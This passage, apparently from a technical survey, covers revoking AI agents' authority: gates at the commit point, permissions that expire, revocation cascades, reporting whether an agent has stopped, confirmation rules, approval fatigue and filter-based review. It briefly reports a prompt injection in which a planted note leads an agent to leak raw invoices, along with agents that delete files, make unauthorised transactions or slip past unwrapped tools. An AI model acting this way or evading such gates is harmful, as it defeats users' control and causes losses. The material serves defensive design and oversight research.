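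SoundGate decides in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The framework may still start an action during an approval pause, but SoundGate holds it. With SoundGate, none of 1,200 runs with live models let an action through during a pause, compared with 215 of 1,200 without it. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python and required no changes to any framework's own code.

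In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, SoundGate released all 20 permitted writes that the agent submitted and typically added 1.1 milliseconds to each. If the wrapper can't reach SoundGate, it refuses the action. After a crash, SoundGate reads its log before it accepts new requests, so it still refuses repeated actions and cancelled runs.

A hold can last indefinitely if nobody answers. To prevent this, the author added a timer that rejects the action after a set time, after which a late approval has no effect. If Maria ignored an order overnight, tapping "approve" on the old message in the morning wouldn't make it go through.

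SoundGate still leaves a short gap between check and use, perhaps a few hundred milliseconds. After it releases a payment, the wrapper has to send the payment to the bank, and SoundGate can't recall it if Maria cancels the run before then. Closing the gap requires a check by the bank itself.

### Authority that ends with the subtask

A principal has less to revoke if permissions end when the agent no longer needs them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which does this for coding agents.

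In his example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it finds it also needs to edit a second file, it asks for access, and PORTICO checks the request against rules written before the task began. If the rules allow it, the agent receives a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and that kind of access. PORTICO withdraws the handle when the tests pass. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new grant.

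The agent can't extend its own access by claiming it still has work to do, because PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test it ran itself or a decision by a logged-in person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same points but never withdrew them. When the agent tried to read the file again after the subtask had ended, PORTICO blocked it in all 10 runs, and the other version allowed it in all 10. The agent completed the task in every run with both versions. In six further cases, the agent tried to write through an old handle, which PORTICO blocked every time and the other version allowed every time.

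These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that withdraws a permission should refuse its later use. The drop in completed runs is more informative. In a set of tasks that often required extra files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permissions. In one group of tests on real code projects, they completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some of the failures happened because PORTICO withdrew access too early or the agent didn't ask for it again.

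The trade may still be worthwhile for a household agent's payments. Suppose Maria's agent needs payment permission for only 2 minutes of a 4-hour evening. If someone hijacks the agent at a random moment that evening, the chance that it has the permission is below 1%, compared with 100% if it held the permission all evening. The hijacker could make the agent ask for the permission again, so the rules for granting it matter as much as the time limit.

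PORTICO also needs an indivisible final check. Its tests handled one request at a time, so a permission couldn't end while an action was under way. If PORTICO handled several requests at once, it would have to check the handle again immediately before each action. Otherwise, an action it had already allowed could take effect after the permission had ended.

### Does every action pass the gate?

CommitGate, SoundGate and PORTICO all assume that every action goes through the check, a property security engineers call complete mediation. A tool that a developer forgot to wrap can send mail or spend money without SoundGate receiving a request.

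*Stop Means Stop* tests several remedies for this practical problem. Scanning the code for unwrapped tools finds some of them but misses calls that the software builds while running. A stronger remedy is to have the operating system block all network connections except the one to SoundGate. A tool the developer forgot to wrap then produces an error the first time it runs, which reveals the mistake before it does harm.

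An agent can also act without the network. In the preprint's tests, writing a file, connecting to another program on the same computer and using shared memory all worked when nothing was blocked, but none worked after the tool's access to the operating system was restricted.

These restrictions apply only to computers that the developer controls. Maria's second agent runs on another firm's machines, where she cannot install a gate or verify that one exists. If a thief copies the first agent's token, he can use it from a computer that has no gate. A check at the shop's commit point covers both cases, because every order has to pass through it.

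The shop has to make sure of this. It may accept orders through its website, its phone app and an interface for programs. If it checks agents' authority only in the interface for programs, an agent that works in Maria's browser will bypass the check. Zhou and Zhang add that a single action by an agent can affect several tools, other agents and outside services. The shop's check covers the order, but not an email that another service sends because of it.

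The check also needs correct information. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the component that looks up approvals falsely reported old ones as current. The preliminary check then passed on all three test systems, and every write that followed was unauthorised.

### When a service offers no such check

Maria can't make her shop rebuild its database. If the shop doesn't check authority when it commits an order, she and her agent's developer have some weaker options.

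They could use a gateway that holds the only credential for the shop. As with SoundGate, a request the gateway has already sent may still take effect after Maria revokes access. If the gateway sends one request at a time, at most one action can take effect this way. If the shop takes 200 milliseconds to process each request and the agent writes every 5 seconds, there is a 4% chance that a request is being processed at the random moment Maria revokes access.

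If the shop supports conditional requests, the gateway can make each order valid only if the basket hasn't changed since the agent last read it. Maria could then block a pending order by changing the basket, for example by removing the coffee machine. The agent can still read the new basket and try again, so she also has to cut off its access.

For purchases, a user can rely on the bank instead of the shop to enforce a revocation. A bank normally checks whether a card is blocked when a shop asks it to approve a payment. If the agent has its own card number, blocking that number can stop a purchase even if the shop doesn't know about the revocation. Blocking the card won't stop the agent from cancelling a repair or sending a message.

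If Maria could never accept an action happening after a revocation, it is safest for her to take the last step herself. The agent can fill the basket or draft the message, and Maria submits it. This works only if the service lets an agent prepare something without also letting it submit. Otherwise, the agent has to work outside her account, for example by sending her a list of what to buy.

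## What happens to work already delegated, queued or under way?

A check at the commit point works only at services that make one. By the time Maria revokes her shopping agent's authority, some of its work may also be outside the agent's control. It may have passed a task to the delivery agent, left an email in a queue, set up a weekly grocery order and reserved a delivery slot. Stopping the agent can also start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents safely, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent.

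### What outlives the grant

Once an action has taken effect, the service may be able to reverse it by restoring the earlier state, as when a courier releases a reserved slot. If it can't, a new action, such as a refund, may compensate for the damage. For some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read, the most anyone can do is report them to Maria.

| Left over from the grant | Who may still be able to stop it | Remedy once it has taken effect |
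|---|---|---|
| Token derived from the agent's token | The server that issued it | Report what its holder did |
| Task passed to a second agent | That agent's operator, or the service where it acts | Depends on the action |
| Email in a queue | The operator of the queue | Report it, perhaps with a correction |
| Weekly grocery order | Whoever runs the schedule | Compensate by returning the goods |
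| Reserved delivery slot | The courier, by refusing to turn it into a booking | Reverse it by releasing the slot |
| Card payment in settlement | Sometimes the shop, before it collects the money | Compensate with a refund |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats compensation as a separate piece of work that someone has to authorise. When Maria revokes the agent's authority, she also removes the permissions it would need to clean up after itself. She can return the coffee machine herself or make a new grant that covers only that return. If she revoked because she no longer trusts the agent, she should return it herself.

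Database designers have planned for this since 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem described sagas, which are long transactions split into steps that each have a compensating step. Suppose the agent reserved a delivery slot, bought a coffee machine and cancelled the repair of the old one. The compensating steps would run in reverse order, rebooking the repair, returning the machine and then releasing the slot. Developers have to write these steps in advance, and a step can fail, for example if the repairer has no free date for a month.

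Nobody should compensate for an action before finding out whether it happened. Zhu and Wang discuss AID-Guard, a 2026 design that treats a request an agent submitted just before a revocation as unresolved, not cancelled, until the service reports a final result or certifies that the request will have no effect. Until then, the agent's software can't safely send a replacement.

### Revoking a whole chain

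If a shopping agent gave a delivery agent a token derived from its own, revoking only the shopping agent's token may leave the delivery agent's working. A cascade revokes an agent together with every agent below it in the delegation chain. The current OAuth standard for revocation has no way to request a cascade, because it deals with one token at a time.

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a revocation request that names an agent instead of a token and includes a cascade depth. A depth of 0 revokes only that agent, and −1 extends the revocation to everything below it. The sender can also set a duration in seconds, which turns the revocation into a suspension, or list the permissions to remove or keep. The server replies with the status of each affected agent and a list of failures. In the draft's example, an administrator revokes one agent after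 a security incident, and the server also revokes three agents below it and 15 tokens in all.

This reply would be much more useful to Maria than the bare success code that servers return now. But the proposal is at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, lists it as an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which doesn't have the IETF's endorsement. The version of 27 April 2026 expires on 29 October 2026, and its security section contains only "TBD". That section will have to specify who may send the request, since a person who can revoke to unlimited depth could shut down all of a company's agents at once.

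The draft also leaves open how the server learns which agents are below which in the delegation chain. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) proposes recording each delegation in the token itself, in a form that others can verify. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) needs no record of the chain, because its request voids all of a user's tokens at one authorisation server and makes her log in again. However, this would also cut off every other program that Maria has connected there.

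A cascade at one authorisation server can't void credentials that another firm issued. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe this as a loss of unilateral reach. An organisation can control every agent in a system it governs alone, but once other organisations' agents take part, it depends on shared rules and on the others' cooperation. Schrock (2026), in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, proposes a signed statement that a delegation or approval has ended, which another firm could verify without contacting the issuer. That firm must still receive the statement and act on it.

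### When the second agent also works for someone else

Maria and her partner, Tom, share an account with a courier. Each has a shopping agent, and both agents have authorised the same delivery agent to handle parcels on that account. The delivery agent uses a translation agent, run by a third firm, for messages to foreign sellers. If Maria revokes her shopping agent with an unlimited cascade, the delivery agent and the translation agent also lose their authority, and no agent is left to handle Tom's parcels.

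Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argue that a revocation should name the link between two agents instead of an agent and everything below it. The system then works out who loses authority:

1. It lists every agent that can trace its authority back to a principal.
2. It removes the withdrawn link.
3. It makes the list again.
4. It revokes the agents that are on the old list but not on the new one.

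In symbols, if *G* is the network of delegations, *e* the withdrawn link and reach(*G*) the set of agents that authority reaches, the agents to revoke are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

When Maria withdraws the link between her shopping agent and the delivery agent, no agent below that link loses authority, because the delivery agent can still trace its authority to Tom. If Tom had never used the delivery agent, both it and the translation agent would lose their authority. A cascade that covered only the delivery agent's own firm would miss the translation agent.

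A server can miss agents if it evaluates simultaneous revocations separately. Suppose Maria and Tom both withdraw their links, and the server checks each order against the original network. Neither order revokes anyone, because the other person's link is still there, so the delivery agent keeps working with no authority from either. In a simulation with 39,991 sets of withdrawn links, combining separate results this way missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. To avoid this, the server has to remove all the links before it makes the new list, or update the network after each order.

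Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 25 LangGraph workflows. In all 320 test cases where an agent lost one source of authority but still had another, VERA kept the agent working and a full cascade cut it off. These results follow from how the methods work, so how often agents are shared matters more. In 13 of the 25 workflows, at least one agent had several sources of authority, but the researchers had designed the workflows themselves. Of 47 workflow graphs they examined from public LangGraph applications, 31 contained a step with more than one predecessor. Such a step isn't necessarily an agent working for two people, so the true frequency of shared agents is unknown.

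VERA lets each firm check the result for itself. Operators sign every delegation they make, along with a list of the delegations their own agents have accepted, so an issuer can't hide Tom's link by leaving it out. For a network of 2,000 agents, it took about 2 milliseconds to work out who loses authority and about half a second to check the signatures. A firm has to do this once per revocation, not for every action.

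The method assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If the courier account required both Maria and Tom to agree, the system would need a different rule, one that stops the delivery agent when either link is withdrawn. The method also gives the wrong result if someone has hijacked the delivery agent, because Tom's link would still let the hijacker act. In that case, Maria and Tom should both revoke the agent's authority entirely.

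VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation, so token lifetimes and delivery delays still determine how many late actions each of these agents can take.

### Why current permissions aren't enough

A list of what each agent may do today isn't enough to decide what should happen to its scheduled work after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its organisation withdraws the grant to the agent's manager. If the agent got its permission only through the manager, the service must refuse the export. If the organisation had also authorised the agent directly, the export may go ahead. Before the withdrawal, the list of current permissions is the same in both cases.

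The service therefore has to record who granted each permission. Choi and colleagues prove that a network of *N* agents can have at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) different histories that agree on every current permission but require different decisions later. With 10 agents, that is about 35 trillion histories. But the record needs only about *N*² bits for each permission, or 125 kilobytes for 1,000 agents.

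A database can store that easily, but a language model working from a summary may not have the facts it needs. The same preprint tested four models on 16 pairs of cases that looked alike but required opposite decisions. Given a short extract of the events, each model got both decisions right in at most 2 pairs. When also given the correct decision from a trusted record, each got 15 or 16 pairs right. A scheduler should look up the decision in such a record when a job is due, and the service should enforce it regardless of the model's output.

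### Following the work as well as the permissions

Even a correct list of who keeps authority doesn't cover work that agents have already sent out. Suppose Maria's shopping agent reserves a $12 express slot with the courier and queues a message asking the delivery agent to pay for it. Maria then revokes the shopping agent's authority. Its operator correctly confirms the cancellation, the authorisation server voids the token, and the agent's program ends. But the delivery agent later picks up the message and pays.

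Zhu and Wang built their protocol for this situation, in September 2026. They call its goal root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant from one principal, and it is quiescent when it can't cause any new protected action at the services the protocol covers. Applied to Maria, the protocol works like this:

1. A central ledger gives her grant a number, say 1. When she revokes, the ledger retires number 1, and from then on no agent can obtain or pass on authority under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and of messages already in transit.
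2. A coordinator finds everything that relies on grant 1, including tokens, tasks, schedules and reservations.
3. Each service puts up a barrier and refuses any action under grant 1 that arrives afterwards. It issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted earlier.
4. The coordinator accounts for every message in transit. Each has a unique number, and must end up accepted into a known task, refused or expired.
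5. Each service signs a statement of what it found. A verifier issues a certificate only if the statements cover every service on the list, agree with each other and leave nothing open.

Her evening might then look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | The ledger retires Maria's grant |
| 21:04:11 | The shop accepts an order for a $40 coffee grinder under the old grant |
| 21:04:12 | The shop puts up its barrier and issues a receipt for the grinder |
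| 21:04:15 | The courier puts up its barrier |
| 21:04:20 | The delivery agent tries to pay for the express slot, and the courier refuses |

The protocol doesn't make revocation instant, as the grinder example shows. An order can still get through after the ledger changes but before the shop's barrier takes effect. But Maria learns exactly what got through, and the barrier stops the payment that cancellation and token revocation missed.

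The delivery agent can meanwhile keep working for Tom. It had been tracking a parcel on the shared account under Maria's grant, although Tom's would have been enough. The system checks that Tom's grant is current and covers the same task, then replaces Maria's grant with his in a single step. The agent can't use this switch to do anything more than it was already doing, and it can't move the express payment to Tom's grant because Tom never authorised that payment. Without an explicit switch, an agent could keep using Maria's authority under Tom's name.

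For each task, the system records the smallest sets of grants that are enough to authorise it. Tracking the parcel has two such sets, {Maria} and {Tom}, so it can continue under Tom's grant alone. A task that needs both grants has only one set, {Maria, Tom}, so it can't continue with just Tom's.

Services can't establish that everything has stopped if each checks only itself. A shop may correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and a courier that it has received nothing, while a message is still travelling between them. Counting the messages sent and matching each to a recorded outcome reveals any that are unaccounted for.

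### What the tests show

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, and all 17 gave the outcomes they had specified in advance. In seven of them, an agent attempted an action under the old grant after a cancellation or revocation:

| Control | Runs | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Grant retired, but no barrier at the service | 1 | Accepted |
| Grant retired and barrier in place | 2 | Refused in both |
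| The same, after the ledger restarted | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a program that had started from outdated records | 1 | Refused |

In the first three rows, the worker had scheduled the action before the controls diverged, so the barrier explains the difference. In both cancellation runs, the program that cancelled the work received an acknowledgement, but the late action still went through. This matches the current MCP and A2A specifications, under which a cancellation is only a request.

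The tests involved no outside service. The "actions" were records in a file on one computer, and the researchers chose the cases to illustrate their rules. The results therefore show that the program follows its design, but not that the design would work with a real bank or courier. The researchers also wrote a separate checker, which rejected all 44 test records they had deliberately altered. This is evidence that the checker can detect mistakes, but it doesn't replace a test by someone else.

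The preprint also contains a proof that the verifier never issues a false certificate. The proof depends on demanding assumptions, such as that the list of services is complete and that every action must pass a barrier. If either is false, the certificate could be wrong.

The protocol refuses to issue a certificate if a service reveals nothing about its pending work and can't put up a barrier. Suppose one courier has no work left from Maria's agent and another still has a delayed payment. If Maria can't see any difference between them, no verifier with the same information can reliably tell which one has stopped. Refusing is the right decision, but a single such service is enough to block the certificate, so many principals could be left without one.

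### Retiring an agent for good

An agent can also leave behind saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings. A note such as "reorder coffee when the price drops" has no authority of its own, but another agent with valid permissions might read it and place the order. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends disabling anything saved that could restart the work, and reviewing the rest before anyone reuses it. The records needed for this should be kept where the agent can't alter them.

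Moon Lee's 2026 technical note *From Revocation to Closure* describes how to verify that an owner has fully decommissioned an agent. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's method, Bounded Agent Closure, sorts the evidence into four groups: authority, execution, commitments and operational state. For Maria's agent, these might cover its tokens, running tasks, unpaid orders and saved notes. The method checks the evidence against a stated definition of "closed", but someone still has to shut everything down and collect the evidence. Zhu and Wang's protocol could supply some of that evidence.

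### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

A principal who asks whether her agent has stopped should get one of three answers. "Stopped" means that every service on the list has blocked the old authority and accounted for earlier work. "Not stopped" means that something is known to be active. "Cannot tell" means that nothing is known to be active but some evidence is missing or contradictory. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, one active task makes the overall answer "not stopped", even if other services haven't replied. The answer can't become "stopped" while any service has yet to reply, however long that takes.

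As the Keycloak test showed, an order may be acknowledged but not enforced. The IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), another draft, separates the delivery of a stop order from its result. The order may be applied, be refused or have no effect, or its result may be unknown.

"Cannot tell" may be a common answer. If each of five services independently replies within a minute 95% of the time, all five do so only 77% of the time. A display that lists each service separately would tell Maria which one to chase. Suppose the grocer still has the agent's weekly order and the translation agent's operator hasn't replied. At 21:05, Maria might see this on her phone:

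> **NOT STOPPED. Your shopping agent's old permissions are still active at one service.**
>
> You revoked them at 21:04:10. We last checked at 21:05:00.
>
> - **Grocer: not stopped.** A weekly order will run on Friday at 08:00. [Cancel this order]
> - **Translation agent: cannot tell.** Its operator hasn't replied, so the agent may still be working for you. [See what it can access]
> - **Shop: stopped at 21:04:12.** One order went through after you revoked permission: coffee grinder, $40. [Ask the shop to cancel]
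> - **Courier: stopped at 21:04:15.** It refused a payment of $12 at 21:04:20.
> - **Mail: stopped at 21:04:12.** No messages went out after you revoked permission.
>
> The delivery agent is still tracking parcels on your shared account, with Tom's permission.

The buttons should work through Maria's own login, because the agent no longer has the authority to fix anything. The last line is fine because she and Tom share the account. If the delivery agent also worked for strangers, the message shouldn't mention them.

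When Maria cancels the grocery order and the grocer confirms that it has blocked the old permissions, the headline should change to "Cannot tell". It should stay that way until the translation agent's operator provides the missing evidence, even if that takes weeks. Meanwhile, she can limit the possible damage by asking the delivery agent's operator to stop sending her messages to the translation agent, and by removing the translation agent's access to anything of hers.

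## When should an action bring a notice, and when a request for confirmation?

Maria revoked her agent's authority only because she happened to notice an order she couldn't explain. If the shop had asked her to confirm it before accepting it, she could have declined that order and let the agent carry on. But her agent may write to services hundreds of times a day, and nobody reads that many requests carefully, so she has to decide which actions deserve her attention.

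An action can get one of four treatments:

- **Proceed and log.** The action goes ahead, and Maria can look it up later.
- **Notify afterwards.** The action goes ahead, and she gets a message about it.
- **Notify and wait.** She gets a message first, and the service holds the action for a set time, called a cancellation window. If she doesn't respond, it goes ahead.
- **Confirm first.** The action doesn't take effect unless she approves it.

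### A rule for sorting actions

The most useful question about an action is whether Maria could put it right for less than, say, $5 in money and trouble if it turned out to be wrong. This differs slightly from whether the action is reversible. An email asking a courier about a parcel can't be recalled, but it does no harm if it was needless. Maria could return a coffee machine to the shop, but packing and posting it might take an hour.

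She should then look for three warning signs:

- The action could cost her more than a limit she has chosen, say $100.
- It could harm someone else, such as her partner, Tom.
- It is new. For example, the agent has never used this shop or paid this person.

| | No warning sign | At least one warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to put right** | Proceed and log | Notify afterwards |
| **Costly to put right** | Notify and wait | Confirm first |

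The one exception should be anything that widens the agent's own access, such as a new password or a higher spending limit. These changes should always need confirmation, because a mistake in one weakens every other control.

Here is how the rule treats ten things Maria's agent might do:

| Action | Cheap to put right? | Warning sign | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put coffee filters in the basket | Yes | None | Proceed and log |
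| Ask the courier about a late parcel | Yes | None | Proceed and log |
| Move Tom's parcel to another day | Yes | Affects Tom | Notify afterwards |
| Start a free trial with a new grocer | Yes, until the trial ends | New | Notify afterwards |
| Place the usual $60 grocery order | No, food can't go back | None | Notify and wait |
| Pay the usual $70 phone bill | No | None | Notify and wait |
| Buy a $180 coffee machine | No | Above the limit | Confirm first |
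| Cancel the repair of the old machine | No, the next free date is a month away | New | Confirm first |
| Permanently delete 200 old emails | No | Possible loss unknown | Confirm first |
| Forward Maria's mail to another address | No | Widens access | Always confirm |

Nobody has tested this rule as a whole, but its parts resemble what some products and users already do. An automatic filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets this filter review all his own coding, but checks each action himself when the agent's work affects other teams.

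After a few good orders from the new grocer, Maria might let the agent shop there as usual, but the software shouldn't make that decision for her just because she keeps tapping "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust.

### Cancellation windows

A cancellation window works well for the grocery order, which is familiar and affordable but can't be returned. The grocer could send Maria the list at 18:00 and hold the order until 20:00.

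The window has to be long enough for her to see the message. Suppose she sees half her notices within 10 minutes and 90% within two hours. With a 10-minute window, half of all wrong orders would go through before she knew about them, compared with 10% for a two-hour window. A delivery due on Friday would still arrive on time after the two-hour wait. The clock should also stop overnight, since she can't cancel anything while she is asleep.

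Some actions can't wait long for confirmation. Concert tickets may sell out in two hours, so Maria would have to confirm the purchase quickly or authorise it in advance up to a certain price.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't answer a request for approval. With a cancellation window, the action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond, so Maria should use one only for actions whose potential losses she can bear. The service or a gateway, not the agent, has to run the timer, and the action still needs the usual check at the commit point when the window ends.

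### How small actions add up

With a limit of $100 per purchase, Maria's agent could buy thirty $99 items without asking. If it bought one every 5 seconds, it would spend $2,970 in two and a half minutes. A single confirmation would have covered only one of those items.

She therefore needs a cap on the total as well, such as $150 in any 24 hours. The period should roll, because a cap that resets at midnight would let the agent spend $150 at 23:59 and another $150 two minutes later. The cap should count orders the shop has accepted but not yet charged. It should also cover all her agents together, since two agents with separate caps could spend $300. When a purchase would exceed the cap, the request for confirmation should show the 24-hour total as well as the item's price.

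Limits can count actions as well as money. Maria can easily restore one email from the bin, but sorting through 5,000 would take her days. A limit of, say, 50 deletions a day, enforced by the mail service, would have stopped an agent like Summer Yue's early.

A spending cap limits the damage but doesn't show what Maria agreed to. PYMNTS describes a customer who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can accept a nonrefundable fare, add insurance and split the trip across several charges, all within the budget. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms the seller offered and what the agent accepted. It also pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

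Harmless steps can also combine into something the principal has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a check of that action alone finds nothing wrong.

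To catch such cases, a monitor has to record where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built one that detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Batching

Maria can reduce the number of requests by approving similar actions together. For example, she can approve eight grocery items for $62 as one decision. She might approve the list without noticing an odd item, so anything with a warning sign should get its own request. Her approval, like any other, should cover only the list she saw.

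People may look at plans more critically than at individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3% of requests to carry out an individual action. Users may reject a safe plan because it is a bad way to do the job, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers in plans.

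The timing of a confirmation request also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared an agent that asked for confirmation at intermediate points with one that asked only at the end. They chose those points by weighing the time a check takes against the work a user would have to redo if an error went unnoticed. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which also cut the average task time by 13.54%.

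In that study, participants could repair the agent's mistakes and redo the work. Its method can help an agent decide when to show Maria a draft shopping list. The method doesn't apply to an irreversible payment, which needs her confirmation before the commit point, even if asking then takes up her time.

### Do people read what they approve?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of requests, and the company later reported 97%.

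These rates don't prove much by themselves. If one action in 500 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. To find out whether people read the requests, someone has to show them one they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

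The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic filter, and no outside group has reported repeating the study. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, although testers who had long sessions may have differed from the rest.

Smaller studies suggest many users find requests a nuisance. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read requests carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear (some cases had both problems). Such reports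 can't show how often requests prevented damage.

Better requests help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
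| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence summary may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the result with the summary was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and had not registered it in advance.

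Even with the best version, the volunteers let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half of all requests were unsafe and they had nothing else to do. Real users see far fewer unsafe requests and are usually busy. A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new view of the agent's work helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong result.

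As users gain experience with Claude Code, many apparently stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. The Decoder, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rises to over 40% by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Supervising this way works only if users are watching and can stop the agent quickly.

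### How reliably do models ask?

In many products, the model decides when to request confirmation. OpenAI publishes test results for this in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The table uses the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Kind of action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100.0% | 100% |
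| High-stakes messages | 99.9% | 98% |
| Actions in general | 91.0% | 94% |

The tests may have changed between the two dates, so small differences mean little. OpenAI also says the 91.0% is an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the test.

These scores are high, but if a model's errors are independent and it asks before 98% of high-stakes messages, it has about a 64% chance of sending at least one of 50 without asking. The 2025 test also measured only how often the agent asked when it should, so an agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%, even though its users would soon have stopped reading the requests.

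Newer models make fewer mistakes that need catching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. Tenten, a developer blog, reports that in OpenAI's own test of computer use, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. Adding an automatic reviewer helped Sol far more, reducing its rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%.

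A service or gateway should still enforce the confirmations that matter most.

### Two hundred requests or ten?

Suppose, for illustration, that Maria's agent makes 200 writes a day and one in 500 is wrong, which gives 40 errors in 100 days. She can confirm every write, or only the 5% that a filter flags. Assume the flagged writes include 90% of the errors.

| | Confirm everything | Confirm what the filter flags |
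|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | About 10 |
| Errors shown to Maria in 100 days | 40 | 36 |
| Share of requests that are wrong | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 28 |
| Errors caught if she spots 60% | 24 | About 22 |
| Errors caught if she spots 80% | 32 | About 29 |

If Maria were equally attentive in both cases, confirming everything would always catch more. The filter wins only if she pays more attention to ten requests than to 200. Let *a* be the share of errors she catches when asked about everything, *f* the share she catches among flagged actions, and *r* the share of errors that the filter flags. The filter catches more errors overall when

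*f* > *a* / *r*

Suppose a user catches 60% of an agent's errors when asked to confirm every action. If a filter instead asks her about only some actions, and those include 90% of the errors, she will catch more errors overall as long as she catches more than 67% (0.6/0.9) of the ones she is shown.

She would have more time for each one. At 33 seconds per decision, the median for the consequence summary, 200 requests take 1 hour and 50 minutes and ten take under 6 minutes. But no study cited here measures whether people catch more errors when a filter selects the requests they see. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer requests may not be enough.

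The formula also shows when a filter is a bad idea. If Maria caught 95% of errors when asked about everything, she would have to catch 106% of the flagged errors to do as well with a filter, which is impossible. A person with three payments a day and the patience to read each request should be asked to confirm all three.

Some errors also do more harm than others. The filter in the example misses 4 errors in 100 days, which is acceptable if they are needless emails, but not if one of them empties Maria's account. Actions that the sorting rule marks "confirm first" should therefore go to her whether or not the filter flags them. The filter can then select which of the other actions to show her.

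### A person or a filter?

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that a person who approves nearly everything no longer works as a safety control. People who hold this view prefer to set strict limits on what an agent can do and have software review its actions within those limits. Anthropic has adopted much of this approach. In August 2026 it made automatic review, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

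Claude Code's auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A model reviews the rest, using the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because these could mislead it. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

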